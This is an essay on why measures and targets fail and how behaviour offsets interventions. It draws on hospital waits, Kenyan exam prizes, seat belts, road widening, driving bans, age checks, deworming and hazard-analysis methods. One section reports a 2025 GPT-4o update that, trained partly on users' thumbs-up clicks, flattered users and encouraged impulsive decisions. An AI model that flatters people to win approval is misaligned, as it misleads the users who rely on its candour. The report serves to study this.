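In the extremal kind, people push the proxy beyond the range where anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so that measured speed stops tracking damage. An overly simple formula can also cause the mistake. Suppose *x* hours of homework a night bring a benefit of 10*x* − *x*² points. For pupils who do up to an hour, the graph is nearly a straight line, reaching 9 points at one hour. A school that extends the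 line to eight hours expects 72 points and gets 16. It could have found this out only by trying longer hours, because more data on pupils who do an hour or less would hardly show the curve.

In the causal kind, the designer's intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. A company that builds many windmills on a windy site may slow the wind that made the site attractive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example from training AI models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are long, but a developer who trains a model for length gets longer answers that are no more informative.

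In the adversarial kind of failure, someone with different aims may exploit a metric the designer already uses, or may respond to a reward the designer has attached to it, as the rat farmers of Hanoi did. Campbell gave the example of a Soviet nail factory that makes only its largest nails when officials judge it by weight, and only its smallest when they judge it by number.

Only the adversarial kind requires another person to respond on purpose. An employer disappointed by the candidate who scored 4 has made a statistical mistake rather than a social one, though critics may assume that the designer of a failed metric forgot about people.

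### One task measured, another not

A reward can also lower total value by drawing effort away from work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, using the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. A test can measure basic skills, but not whether a teacher has encouraged curiosity or creative thinking.

Suppose that without a bonus a teacher spends four hours a week on each kind of teaching. With a bonus for test results, the teacher spends more time on basic skills. Half of each extra hour comes out of the unmeasured work and half out of the teacher's free time. An hour on basic skills is worth 1 unit to the pupils:

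| Bonus | Hours on measured work | Hours on unmeasured work | Total value if an unmeasured hour is worth 1 | Total value if an unmeasured hour is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Large | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |

With the large bonus, the teacher works ten hours instead of eight and spends twice as long on basic skills, and the scores presumably rise. If unmeasured work is worth three times as much, the pupils are still worse off. In general, the bonus raises total value only if

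*B*₁ > *k* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of an hour of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of an hour of unmeasured work, and *k* is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. Here *k* is 0.5, so the bonus does harm whenever unmeasured work is worth more than twice as much. (The table leaves out the cost of the teacher's extra effort, which makes the case for a bonus weaker.) In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best rate of bonus is proportional to *B*₁ − *kB*₂. It is also lower if the test is noisy and the teacher dislikes risk, because the school then has to compensate the teacher for an unpredictable income.

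They also describe an extreme case in which any bonus is a mistake. A homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes, and the job is worthless without some care. If an hour spent on speed tires the builder as much as an hour spent on care, even a small bonus for speed leads the builder to put all their effort into speed, so the homeowner does better to pay a fixed price.

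This result holds only if the builder is willing to do some careful work for a fixed price. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working, up to a limit. If people did nothing without a bonus, the bonus would have no careful work to displace.

Some evidence suggests that employers already act on this. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. The model predicts this, along with lower commissions for employees. They also observe that contracts often reward prompt completion in commercial building, where buyers can check quality more easily, but rarely in home renovation. They concede that the reason may simply be that homeowners often change the design halfway through.

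Nobody in this model is ignorant. The teacher understands the bonus, and the school may predict exactly how much test scores will rise. If the school also knows what the bonus will displace, but offers it anyway because inspectors see only the scores, then the school has an incentive problem too.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

Around 2000, the British government began pressing English hospitals hard to shorten waiting times, and managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs. In 2001 the National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported that nine hospital trusts had inappropriately adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. The government also set a target for emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge patients within four hours. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood (2006) describe patients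 who waited in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of seeing them in time.

Patients also benefited. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper et al., 2010) compared waits for planned treatment in England with those in Scotland, which has a similar health service but didn't apply the same pressure. Waits fell in England relative to Scotland. The study found no sign that English hospitals had achieved this by neglecting less closely monitored care, or that patients left hospital in worse health.

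In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye studied the four-hour target. An unusually large number of patients left emergency departments just before the four hours were up, so they used the rest of the distribution to estimate what waiting times would have been without this spike. They found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and lowered mortality by 14%. Doctors also ordered more treatment and admitted more patients to wards, which is expensive and ends the measured wait.

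Gruber and colleagues found strongly suggestive evidence that shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, saved the lives. Some of the admissions in the spike at four hours were probably unnecessary, and a critic who saw only the spike could easily take it for proof of gaming. The target was still worth having, though it changed what doctors did in ways its designers may not have wanted.

### Exam prizes for Kenyan teachers

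Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer (2010) report a less encouraging result in *Teacher Incentives*. They randomly chose 50 of 100 Kenyan primary schools for a two-year programme that gave teachers prizes for pupils' exam results. The prizes were worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary.

In the second year, pupils in the prize schools scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the exams that counted towards the prizes, but no better on other exams. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but didn't come to school more often or set more homework. The gains disappeared after the programme ended.

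Because the schools that offered prizes were chosen at random, the results are strong evidence that the prizes raised scores without producing much lasting learning. The case is closer to causal failure, because teachers had found a way to raise scores that did little for the learning the scores were supposed to measure. It doesn't fit the multitask model very well, since teachers seem to have added exam coaching without cutting the other work that the researchers recorded.

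### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

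Some invented numbers show how a useful extra signal can do this. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' clicks give them 5 and 9:

| Weight on users' clicks | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

Flattering responses score highest once the weight on clicks exceeds one third. Users clicked on what they liked, and training produced more of whatever earned clicks. This didn't require users to change their behaviour or try to manipulate the model.

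OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. Before the launch, OpenAI had a small number of users try the new model and looked at their clicks, which answers they preferred and how much they used it. A model trained to please users tends to do well on such a test whether or not its answers are good for them. None of the checks required before a launch measured flattery directly.

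OpenAI had reason to suspect a problem. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and some expert testers said that the new model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company gave these few testers' impressions less weight than the numbers and launched the model because users had reacted well. It later said that "this was the wrong call". It also forecast badly. In a statement of 29 April, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

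OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery before launches and to hold back a model based on testers' judgement, even when the measurements look good. If it then trains its models to pass the flattery test, the test could also become an unreliable measure.

### Papers their authors may not understand

Researchers have long competed to get papers into STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Until recently, it was hard to write a good paper on an open problem without understanding the problem, so a good paper was also evidence that its authors could explain the work and answer questions about it. That proxy stopped working because of a new technology, not because papers had newly become a target.

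STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to produce papers that solve important problems without this understanding. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, says that work of the quality major conferences publish, but done almost entirely by AI, is becoming more frequent. So a paper can still be good evidence of a new result when it is no longer good evidence that its authors understand it. This matters to STOC because researchers also meet there to learn from each other.

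The organisers changed several rules for STOC 2027. The *Call for Papers* limits each author to five submissions, requires authors to give their names, and makes every submission public. Authors must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. The *Author Video Instructions* treat a paper without a video as withdrawn and let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

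These designers considered how people would respond, and forecast it fairly well. STOC had received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's list, published in November 2026, had 1,665. Some may since have dropped out for lack of a video.

The cap on papers per person doesn't limit how many people submit, and it gives groups a reason to list fewer authors on each paper. Three researchers can submit five papers if they sign everything together, but 15 if they sign separately. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, set its own limits for 2027 of 20 papers per author, and one for authors who have never published at a major conference in AI or related fields. The STOC organisers report that ICLR still has about 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 a year earlier. Nobody knows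 how many either conference would have received without a cap.

The video is a new proxy for understanding. It is harder to fake than a paper because an author has to appear and explain the proof, though they could still learn a script that an AI wrote. If each video lasts 25 minutes, watching all 1,665 would take about 694 hours, or seven hours per member of the 99-person programme committee. Reviewers don't have to watch them, and the organisers describe all the new rules as experiments.

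### When an imperfect target is better than none

Defenders of targets can fairly say that every measure is imperfect, so a list of failures doesn't show that organisations would do better without measures. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) accepts that metrics are useful for measuring systems and motivating people, and blames naive use for the damage. Having no measure can also cause harm. The British banks that kept no central record of phantom withdrawals couldn't see how customers were losing money.

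A target is more likely to help if people value the thing it measures for its own sake. A shorter wait in an emergency department is good for patients even if nothing else improves, but a higher exam score is worth little to a Kenyan pupil who has learned nothing more. In the multitask model, even a crude measure is worth rewarding if doing so crowds out little unmeasured work, or work of little value. A target also displaces less good work if staff would do the job badly without one.

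For a target to work, cheating has to be harder than improving, at least for most people. Suppose a target cuts the number of reported long waits by 1,000, but hospitals falsified 300 of those reductions. The other 700 patients were treated sooner, which may well justify the target. If hospitals falsified 900, the target probably isn't justified, and officials who trust the figures will think they have solved a problem that is almost as bad as before.

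The amount of pressure also matters, because proxies are least reliable at extreme scores, and honest improvement is likely to be hardest there. England's government first wanted every emergency patient to leave within four hours, then relaxed the target to 98% because some patients needed to stay longer for medical reasons. A 100% target would have forced staff to either move those patients too early or falsify their times.

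## How far behaviour offsets technical gains

Most people who argue about side effects accept that behaviour changes when a device or rule does, but they disagree about how much. The economist Sam Peltzman began the best-known dispute in 1975 with a paper arguing that American car safety rules had saved no lives. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he says that critics don't dispute the basic theory, only "the magnitude of this response in specific cases".

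Measuring an offset requires both the engineers' forecast of the direct effect and an estimate of what would have happened without the intervention, which nobody can observe.

### Seat belts

Peltzman's theory, now called risk compensation, is that drivers who feel better protected take more risks, such as by driving faster, and so give up some of the safety they gained.

From 1966, federal rules required new American cars to have seat belts and other safety devices. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without them, so the devices should have cut deaths by about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). Peltzman used data from earlier years to predict the death rate without the rules, and found that the actual rate was no lower, an offset of about 100%. Fewer people died inside cars, but more pedestrians died and there were more accidents.

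This method is weak because anything else that changed after 1966 could have affected the result. The finding also reverses when the model separates motorcycles from cars. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset in similar data, but the devices' direct effects were much larger. Peltzman now calls the 1975 study "primitive" and would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it.

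Mandatory seat belt laws allowed a better test, because American states passed them at different times from December 1984 onwards. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data from all 50 states and Washington, DC, for 1983 to 1997, including rates of belt use.

People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, so a simple comparison of belt use and deaths makes belts look harmful. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws caused. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers just for not wearing a belt, and by 11 points if police needed another reason to stop them.

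If seat belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die, since they have no belts to protect them. Cohen and Einav found that belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them. The second result isn't very precise, and in one version of the analysis a 10% rise in belt use could have meant anything from about 3% fewer deaths outside cars to 2% more.

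They also estimated that raising national belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, which is 46% to 73% below the government's figure of 5,536. The official forecast may have been too high, perhaps because belts protect people less than the government thought. More careless driving by people wearing belts could also explain the gap, but it should have killed more people outside cars too, and there was no good evidence of that.

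Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let police stop drivers for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5% to 9%. Most of their estimates showed no effect on anyone else, but there were a few exceptions. For example, when they gave larger states more weight, states that moved from weaker to stronger enforcement tended to have more deaths outside cars. Some risk compensation may therefore occur, but there is little support for an offset near 100%.

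Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, reached a similar conclusion from other evidence, including test-track results in which drivers chose much the same speeds with and without a belt. Evans's range for belt laws corresponds to an offset between −20% and 10%. At the negative end, belts would make drivers slightly more careful.

### Brakes, engines and painted crossings

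Drivers seem to respond much more to changes they can feel. In one experiment that Evans describes, people in a stationary car chose the last moment they would cross in front of an oncoming one. Sometimes the experimenters limited the car's acceleration. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, but they accepted gaps 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the gain.

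Antilock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. An analysis of past crashes predicted that they would reduce severe crashes in Germany by 10% to 15%. Researchers in Munich then randomly assigned taxi drivers cars with or without them. The drivers with antilock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, but the total did not change. The extra crashes were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so the brakes probably still reduced harm.

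Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied antilock brakes and airbags using data on individual drivers, because most earlier tests had used national or state totals. They accounted for cautious people being more likely to buy safety features, and found that neither device significantly reduced collisions or injuries.

Racing drivers have more to gain from speed than almost anyone. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

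Painting pedestrian crossings may have made them more dangerous. Evans cites a five-year study of 400 painted and 400 unpainted crossings. Cars hit 177 people on the painted crossings and 31 on the unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk was still about twice as high after allowing for this. Evans thinks the paint made pedestrians feel safe without making drivers more careful. Nobody chose at random which crossings to paint, though, so the painted ones may have been more dangerous to begin with.

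People also adapt to changes that look dangerous. Road deaths fell substantially in Sweden and Iceland when they switched from driving on the left to the right, though both countries had expected more accidents. Everyone knew about the switch and presumably drove very carefully.

### Energy efficiency in a home and in an economy

Energy economists have often estimated the direct rebound effect, which is the extra use of a machine that has become cheaper to run. UKERC concluded in a 2007 review that, in rich countries, this effect probably cancels less than 30% of the expected saving for home heating and cooling, and perhaps about 10% for cars. People will buy only so much extra heating because they don't want their homes to keep getting hotter.

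The offset across a whole economy can be much larger. Suppose efficient boilers are expected to save a country 100 units of gas. Households keep their homes warmer, which uses 15 units. They spend the money they save on flights and furniture, which take another 10 units of energy to provide. Lower demand for gas also makes it cheaper, so factories use 20 units more. The total offset is 45%, but a researcher who measures only heating will report 15%.

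Comparing households with and without the new boiler can't reveal the effect of cheaper gas, because both groups pay the same price. One household is also too small to change that price. If a whole country's demand falls, the share of the saving that other buyers cancel is roughly:

price offset = *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*)

When the price falls by 1%, buyers increase their use by *d*% and producers cut supply by *s*%. If *d* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.6, other buyers cancel a third of the saving. If producers sell the same amount whatever the price, *s* is zero and other buyers cancel the whole saving.

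Efficiency can also make the economy grow, which increases energy use further. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that using coal more efficiently would lead Britain to burn more of it. According to *The rebound effect* (Stern, 2025), researchers still argue for and against this "backfire" hypothesis.

Stern (2020) says nobody has a definitive estimate of economy-wide rebound, but some evidence suggests it is large. Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and Stern looked for falls in American energy use that changes in prices or output couldn't explain, treated them as gains in efficiency, and tracked energy use afterwards. Nearly all the saving disappeared within about four years. However, some of those falls may have had temporary causes, such as a mild winter, in which case energy use returning to normal would have looked like rebound.

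A designer who cites a 10% rebound for cars and a critic who cites 100% for the economy may both be using respectable estimates, because the estimates measure different things. The economy-wide figure matters more for climate policy, but it is much less certain than the figure for a single product because estimating it requires stronger assumptions.

### Wider roads

When widening a road speeds up traffic, it attracts more driving, which researchers call induced traffic. Without this extra driving, a city that added 10% to its motorway lanes would have about 9% less traffic per lane (1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 0.91).

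Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, compared interstate highways in 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. A correlation between roads and traffic doesn't prove that roads cause traffic, because governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. They may also build roads to help declining cities, which would make the effect of roads on traffic look smaller than it is.

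Duranton and Turner compared how roads and traffic changed over time within each city. They also predicted the size of each city's road network from a 1947 highway plan, railway routes of 1898 and the routes of explorers between 1835 and 1850. Modern roads often follow these old routes, but traffic in 1983 can't have influenced where explorers travelled more than a century earlier.

"The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion" (Duranton and Turner, 2011) concludes that traffic on US interstates grows about 1% for each 1% increase in total lane length. Ten per cent more lanes therefore bring about 10% more traffic, and each lane is about as busy as before. One of the paper's simpler methods gave 0.86% instead of 1%. At that rate, 10% more lanes would reduce traffic per lane by 1.3%, compared with 9% if traffic did not grow, so the added traffic would still offset about 85% of the reduction.

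The extra traffic came from residents who drove more, from lorries and other commercial vehicles, and from people who moved to the city. Little of it was diverted from other roads. Duranton and Turner also found no evidence that public transport reduced traffic, presumably because other drivers fill the road space freed when people take the bus.

Between 1983 and 2003, interstate traffic in the average American metropolitan area rose by 105%, while lane length rose by only 12%. Most of the increase in traffic must have had causes other than new roads, such as rising population or income.

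The extra trips also benefit the people who make them, so a road with an offset of 100% has failed only if its purpose was to reduce congestion, which is often the reason officials give for building it.

### Mexico City's driving ban

In November 1989 Mexico City banned most cars from the roads for one weekday a week, chosen by the last digit of the number plate. The ban covered 2.3 million vehicles, so it should have kept 20% of them, or 460,000, off the road each weekday.

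In *The Effect of Driving Restrictions on Air Quality in Mexico City*, Davis (2008) compared hourly pollution readings from before and after the driving ban started and found no evidence of cleaner air. The offset was therefore about 100%. Davis also found that the number of vehicles increased, and concluded that people had bought second cars, many of them old and dirty, with different plates. Others took taxis, which were among the dirtiest vehicles in the city. In the magazine *Resources*, Davis put the cost to drivers at more than $300 million a year.

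The city extended the ban to Saturdays in July 2008. The offset is easier to calculate this time because analysts had forecast that vehicles would emit 17% less carbon monoxide and 16% less nitrogen oxides on Saturdays. Vehicles produce 99% of the city's carbon monoxide, so the amount in the air should also have fallen by about 17%. *Saturday Driving Restrictions Fail to Improve Air Quality in Mexico City* (Davis, 2017) found a fall of 2.8%, an offset of about 83%. The other seven pollutants barely changed or rose slightly. Use of buses and light rail didn't increase, and Davis suspects that people got lifts or took taxis.

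The forecast of 16% or 17% seems to have made little allowance for drivers adapting. The weekday ban had already been running for nearly 19 years, so the error looks more like poor forecasting than bad luck.

There is only poor evidence that the ban backfired because everyone bought a second car, though many people remember the case that way. Vehicle registrations rose by a similar amount in Mexico as a whole, including in states without a ban. Only about 1.2% of households in Mexico City own two cars that are both likely to be covered by the ban. Most cars without an exemption are used on only two or three weekdays, so many drivers could do their shopping on a different day. At least 145 academic papers mention the second-car theory, but only nine present any evidence on it.

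Similar bans have worked better elsewhere. Of 40 studies of them in various cities, 20 found less pollution or congestion, 11 had mixed results, and 9 found no improvement or worse conditions. Most studies of Beijing found improvements, even though nearly half of the drivers covered by the ban admitted in one survey to breaking it.

### New York's congestion charge

Since January 2025, most car drivers have paid $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan at peak times. Like Kentucky's bail recommendation, the charge has no direct effect for behaviour to offset. But drivers could still have defeated its purpose, for example by taking longer routes around the zone and clogging other streets.

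Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, compared speeds from Google Maps with an estimate, based on other cities, of what speeds would have been without the charge. In the latest version of the study, speeds inside the zone rose by 11%, compared with an earlier figure of 10%. Speeds outside the zone rose most on roads that drivers use to reach it. Drivers outside the zone gained little per trip, but there were so many of them that their total gain was larger than that of the drivers who paid.

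A separate study, *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026), found that ambulance crews responded faster, with little evidence that traffic had moved to neighbouring areas. Co-author Brad Humphreys told Fortune (2026) that "we don't find any displacement effect".

Researchers disagree about how much congestion pricing reduces air pollution. Cook and colleagues found little effect on air quality, while a study described in Harvey's *Congestion pricing is working in New York City* (2025) found cleaner air throughout the metropolitan area.

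New drivers didn't fill the empty space inside the zone, as they do on a widened road, because anyone tempted by the faster streets still has to pay $9. Outside the zone, nothing stops people from driving more, so the gains there could shrink over the next few years. Duranton and Turner measured changes over decades.

### Age checks online

Many American states now require pornography websites to check that visitors are adults. If nobody changed their behaviour, children would lose access to the sites that obey the law. But users can switch to a site that ignores it, or use a VPN to appear to be in another state or country.

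*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (David Lang and colleagues, 2025) compared Google searches in states with and without age-verification laws. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by 51%. Searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by 48%, and searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

These figures show that many people looked for a way round the law, but they don't measure how much of its effect was offset. Suppose the complying site started with 100 searches. If the other site also started with 100, its gain of 48 would nearly match the complying site's loss of 51. If it started with 25, it would gain only 12. Most of the searches probably came from adults, who may use a VPN to avoid showing identification. The laws could keep out many 12-year-olds while most adults get round them, or the reverse.

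Britain introduced similar checks on 25 July 2025. The regulator, Ofcom, reported that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. A researcher who measured only the first month would have greatly overestimated the lasting response.

Australia has banned under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. The government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This shows the companies acted, but one child may have had several accounts, and some children will have opened new ones with a false age. To measure the offset, researchers would have to follow the same children before and after the ban and record everything they use.

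### Deworming and pupils who took no pills

Designers can also overlook an effect because it is good. Intestinal worms spread through contaminated soil and water, so treating one child makes others less likely to catch them. In *Worms* (2004), Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer studied a programme that introduced deworming pills in stages at 75 Kenyan primary schools. Absence fell by about a quarter in the treated schools. Pupils there who hadn't taken the pills also had fewer worms and came to school more often.

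An ordinary drug trial could miss most of this benefit. Suppose absence falls by 8 percentage points among treated pupils and by 5 among their untreated classmates. A trial that compares the two groups would measure a benefit of only 3 points, because the untreated pupils benefited too. Miguel and Kremer avoided this problem by comparing whole schools.

Miguel and Kremer also reported benefits for schools up to 6 kilometres from treated schools. In 2015 Alexander Aiken, Calum Davey and colleagues reanalysed the data and found errors in the original computer code. Once these were corrected, there was no longer good evidence of benefits beyond about 3 kilometres. Miguel and Kremer acknowledged a mistake but argued that the benefits closer to treated schools remained. Davey and colleagues also argued that the result for attendance depended on how researchers combined the two years of data.

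The evidence that untreated pupils had fewer worms is stronger than the evidence that they attended school more often. Reviews of many trials have found little average benefit from mass deworming for schooling or growth, though some of those trials took place where few children had serious infections.

This benefit came mostly from biology rather than a change in behaviour, so it isn't strictly a negative offset. But a designer who counts only the people treated will still undervalue the programme.

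### Why some offsets are larger

The table runs roughly from benefits beyond the target to backfire.

| Intervention | Expected if behaviour stayed the same | Measured result | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deworming in Kenya | Treated pupils benefit | Untreated classmates benefit too | None, with an extra benefit of disputed size |
| New York's congestion charge | No effect, since it works through behaviour | Speeds up 11% in the zone, and also up outside | Not defined, with an extra benefit outside the zone |
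| Seat belt laws | Fewer deaths in cars | 5–9% fewer with strong enforcement, little sign of harm to others | Near zero (−20% to 10%) |
| Efficient heating, cooling and cars | Full energy saving | At least 70% of it, perhaps 90% for cars | Below 30%, perhaps 10% for cars |
| Faster acceleration | 0.50 seconds more safety margin | 0.13 seconds more | 74% |
| Saturday driving ban | 17% less carbon monoxide | 2.8% less | About 83% |
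| 10% more interstate lanes | 9% less traffic per lane | 0–1.3% less | 85–100% |
| Energy efficiency, whole economy | Full energy saving | Very uncertain | Perhaps close to 100% |
| Antilock brakes in taxis | 10–15% fewer severe crashes | Same number of crashes, but milder ones | About 100% for crashes, less for harm |
| Painted crossings | Lower risk | Risk about twice as high | Above 100%, if the paint was the cause |

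People can't respond to a change they don't notice. Evans gives the example of steel beams inside car doors, which protect people in a side collision. Few drivers know whether their car has them, so the offset must be close to zero. But people don't always offset a change they do notice. Everyone notices a seat belt, yet drivers don't seem to take many more risks when they wear one. A driver feels the effect of better brakes at every junction, while a belt makes a difference only in a crash, which most drivers rarely experience.

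People also need to gain something from changing their behaviour. A racing driver can use a safer car to drive faster laps, and a commuter on a wider road gets home sooner, but someone whose living room is already warm gains little from more heating. The gain can also shrink as people respond. Once a widened road is as slow as before, it stops attracting extra drivers, which may be why the offset for roads is close to 100% and not far above it.

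The other condition is that people have a substitute. Drivers in Mexico City could call a taxi or ask a neighbour for a lift, and people who meet an age check can open another website. A substitute can also help the designer. New York's charge works because drivers can take the subway or travel at another time. Before launch, a designer can ask what people will do instead, and whether that would cause the same harm as the behaviour the intervention discourages.

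These conditions are a reasonable guide, but they come from the same cases they are supposed to explain. Someone who had seen only the results for antilock brakes might have predicted a large offset for seat belts as well. To test the conditions properly, researchers would have to use them to predict offsets that nobody has measured yet.

These cases are also not a random sample of interventions. Economists study seat belts and road building because people argue about them and governments collect good data on deaths and traffic. Minor changes, such as a better door hinge, rarely get studied. The table shows that offsets can range from about zero to above 100%, but a designer can't use the average of its rows to predict the offset for a new product.

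## Methods for finding social effects and the evidence that they work

When past cases can't be used to predict a new product's offset, a designer has to estimate it another way. Reminders to consider users help a team that has never thought about them, but once it expects people to travel more, it needs to measure how much more.

Researchers have mostly tested whether these methods make people list more concerns, because concerns are easy to count. A longer list doesn't show that the product turns out better, since a team can list 30 concerns and then launch the design it would have launched anyway.

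### Hazard analysis that includes people

Safety engineers have long used two methods to work out how a machine could hurt someone. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an analyst considers how each component could fail. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

These methods can miss accidents in which nothing breaks. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' motion triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until tow trucks arrived.

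Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such problems. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to three AI systems, including a Dutch program meant to warn clinicians that a premature baby may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A much simplified analysis of a warning system like this one might go as follows:

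1. The analyst lists the people with a stake in the system and what each could lose. A baby could die of an untreated infection, or suffer from antibiotics it didn't need. The analyst then describes the dangerous states, called hazards, that could lead to these losses, such as "an infected baby goes untreated for more than six hours".
2. The analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, and what information comes back. Managers set staffing levels, clinicians decide on treatment, and the program sends clinicians a risk estimate. Everyone in the diagram acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong.
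3. The analyst takes each action in the diagram and considers four ways it could create a hazard.
4. The analyst works out why somebody might act in that way, and writes requirements to prevent it.

For the action "clinician gives antibiotics", the third step might produce this table:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | An infected baby gets no antibiotics |
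| Somebody takes it | A healthy baby gets antibiotics |
| Wrong time or order | An infected baby gets antibiotics hours after the first alarm |
| Wrong duration | Treatment stops before the infection has cleared, or continues after tests show there is none |

Behavioural responses come up mainly in the last step, when the analyst asks why a clinician might respond hours late. Perhaps nine of the last ten alarms were false, so the clinician finishes another job first. Or perhaps the alarm has stayed silent, and the clinician takes this as proof that the baby is well and examines the baby less often. The analyst could then require the hospital to track how often alarms are right and how quickly staff respond.

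Leveson and Thomas stress that control is different from obedience, so an analyst shouldn't assume that people will follow an instruction. An STPA of Kentucky's bail reform would have had to consider that judges might ignore the recommendation. But Leveson and Thomas also advise drawing the system's boundary around the parts that designers have some control over. A road planner who does this could include traffic signals and existing drivers but leave out the people who will move to the city because the road is faster.

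Leveson and Thomas claim that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They helped to create the method, so an outside test is more convincing. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, randomly divided 21 students into three groups. Each group used each method once, on the software for train doors, antilock brakes or an aircraft collision warning system:

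| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most requirements but took the longest, which doesn't fit the claim about cost, although the students were beginners. It still found slightly more per hour than FMEA. The first column adds up to 100%, so it shows each method's share of the combined list of requirements, not the proportion of real dangers it found. Three group reports per method are too few for the exact figures to be reliable.

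*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) suggests a better test: comparing an analyst's list of hazards with those people report over the system's lifetime. Leveson and Thomas mention a similar test in their handbook, in which analysts studied systems that had already had an accident, without knowing about it. In some cases only the analysts using STPA found the cause, but Leveson and Thomas don't say how many cases there were.

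The work can also take a long time. To analyse an automated insulin system, Rismani met its researchers every month for eight months. For image generators, she held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people.

### Imagining that the project has failed

A premortem takes much less time and is good at bringing out problems that somebody on the team already suspects. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the procedure. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly, and everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons, including ones they would normally keep to themselves. They read these out one at a time, starting with the project manager, until nobody has a new one. The manager then looks for ways to improve the plan.

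In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. During the premortem, a member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting said that one of the algorithms wouldn't fit easily on some laptops in the field, so users would wait hours for a result. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem couldn't have revealed the problem if nobody in the room had known about the laptops, so a team designing an alarm for nurses should probably invite a nurse to its premortem.

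Klein cites a 1989 study as showing that people who imagine an event has already happened are 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the study only counted reasons and didn't assess whether they were any good.

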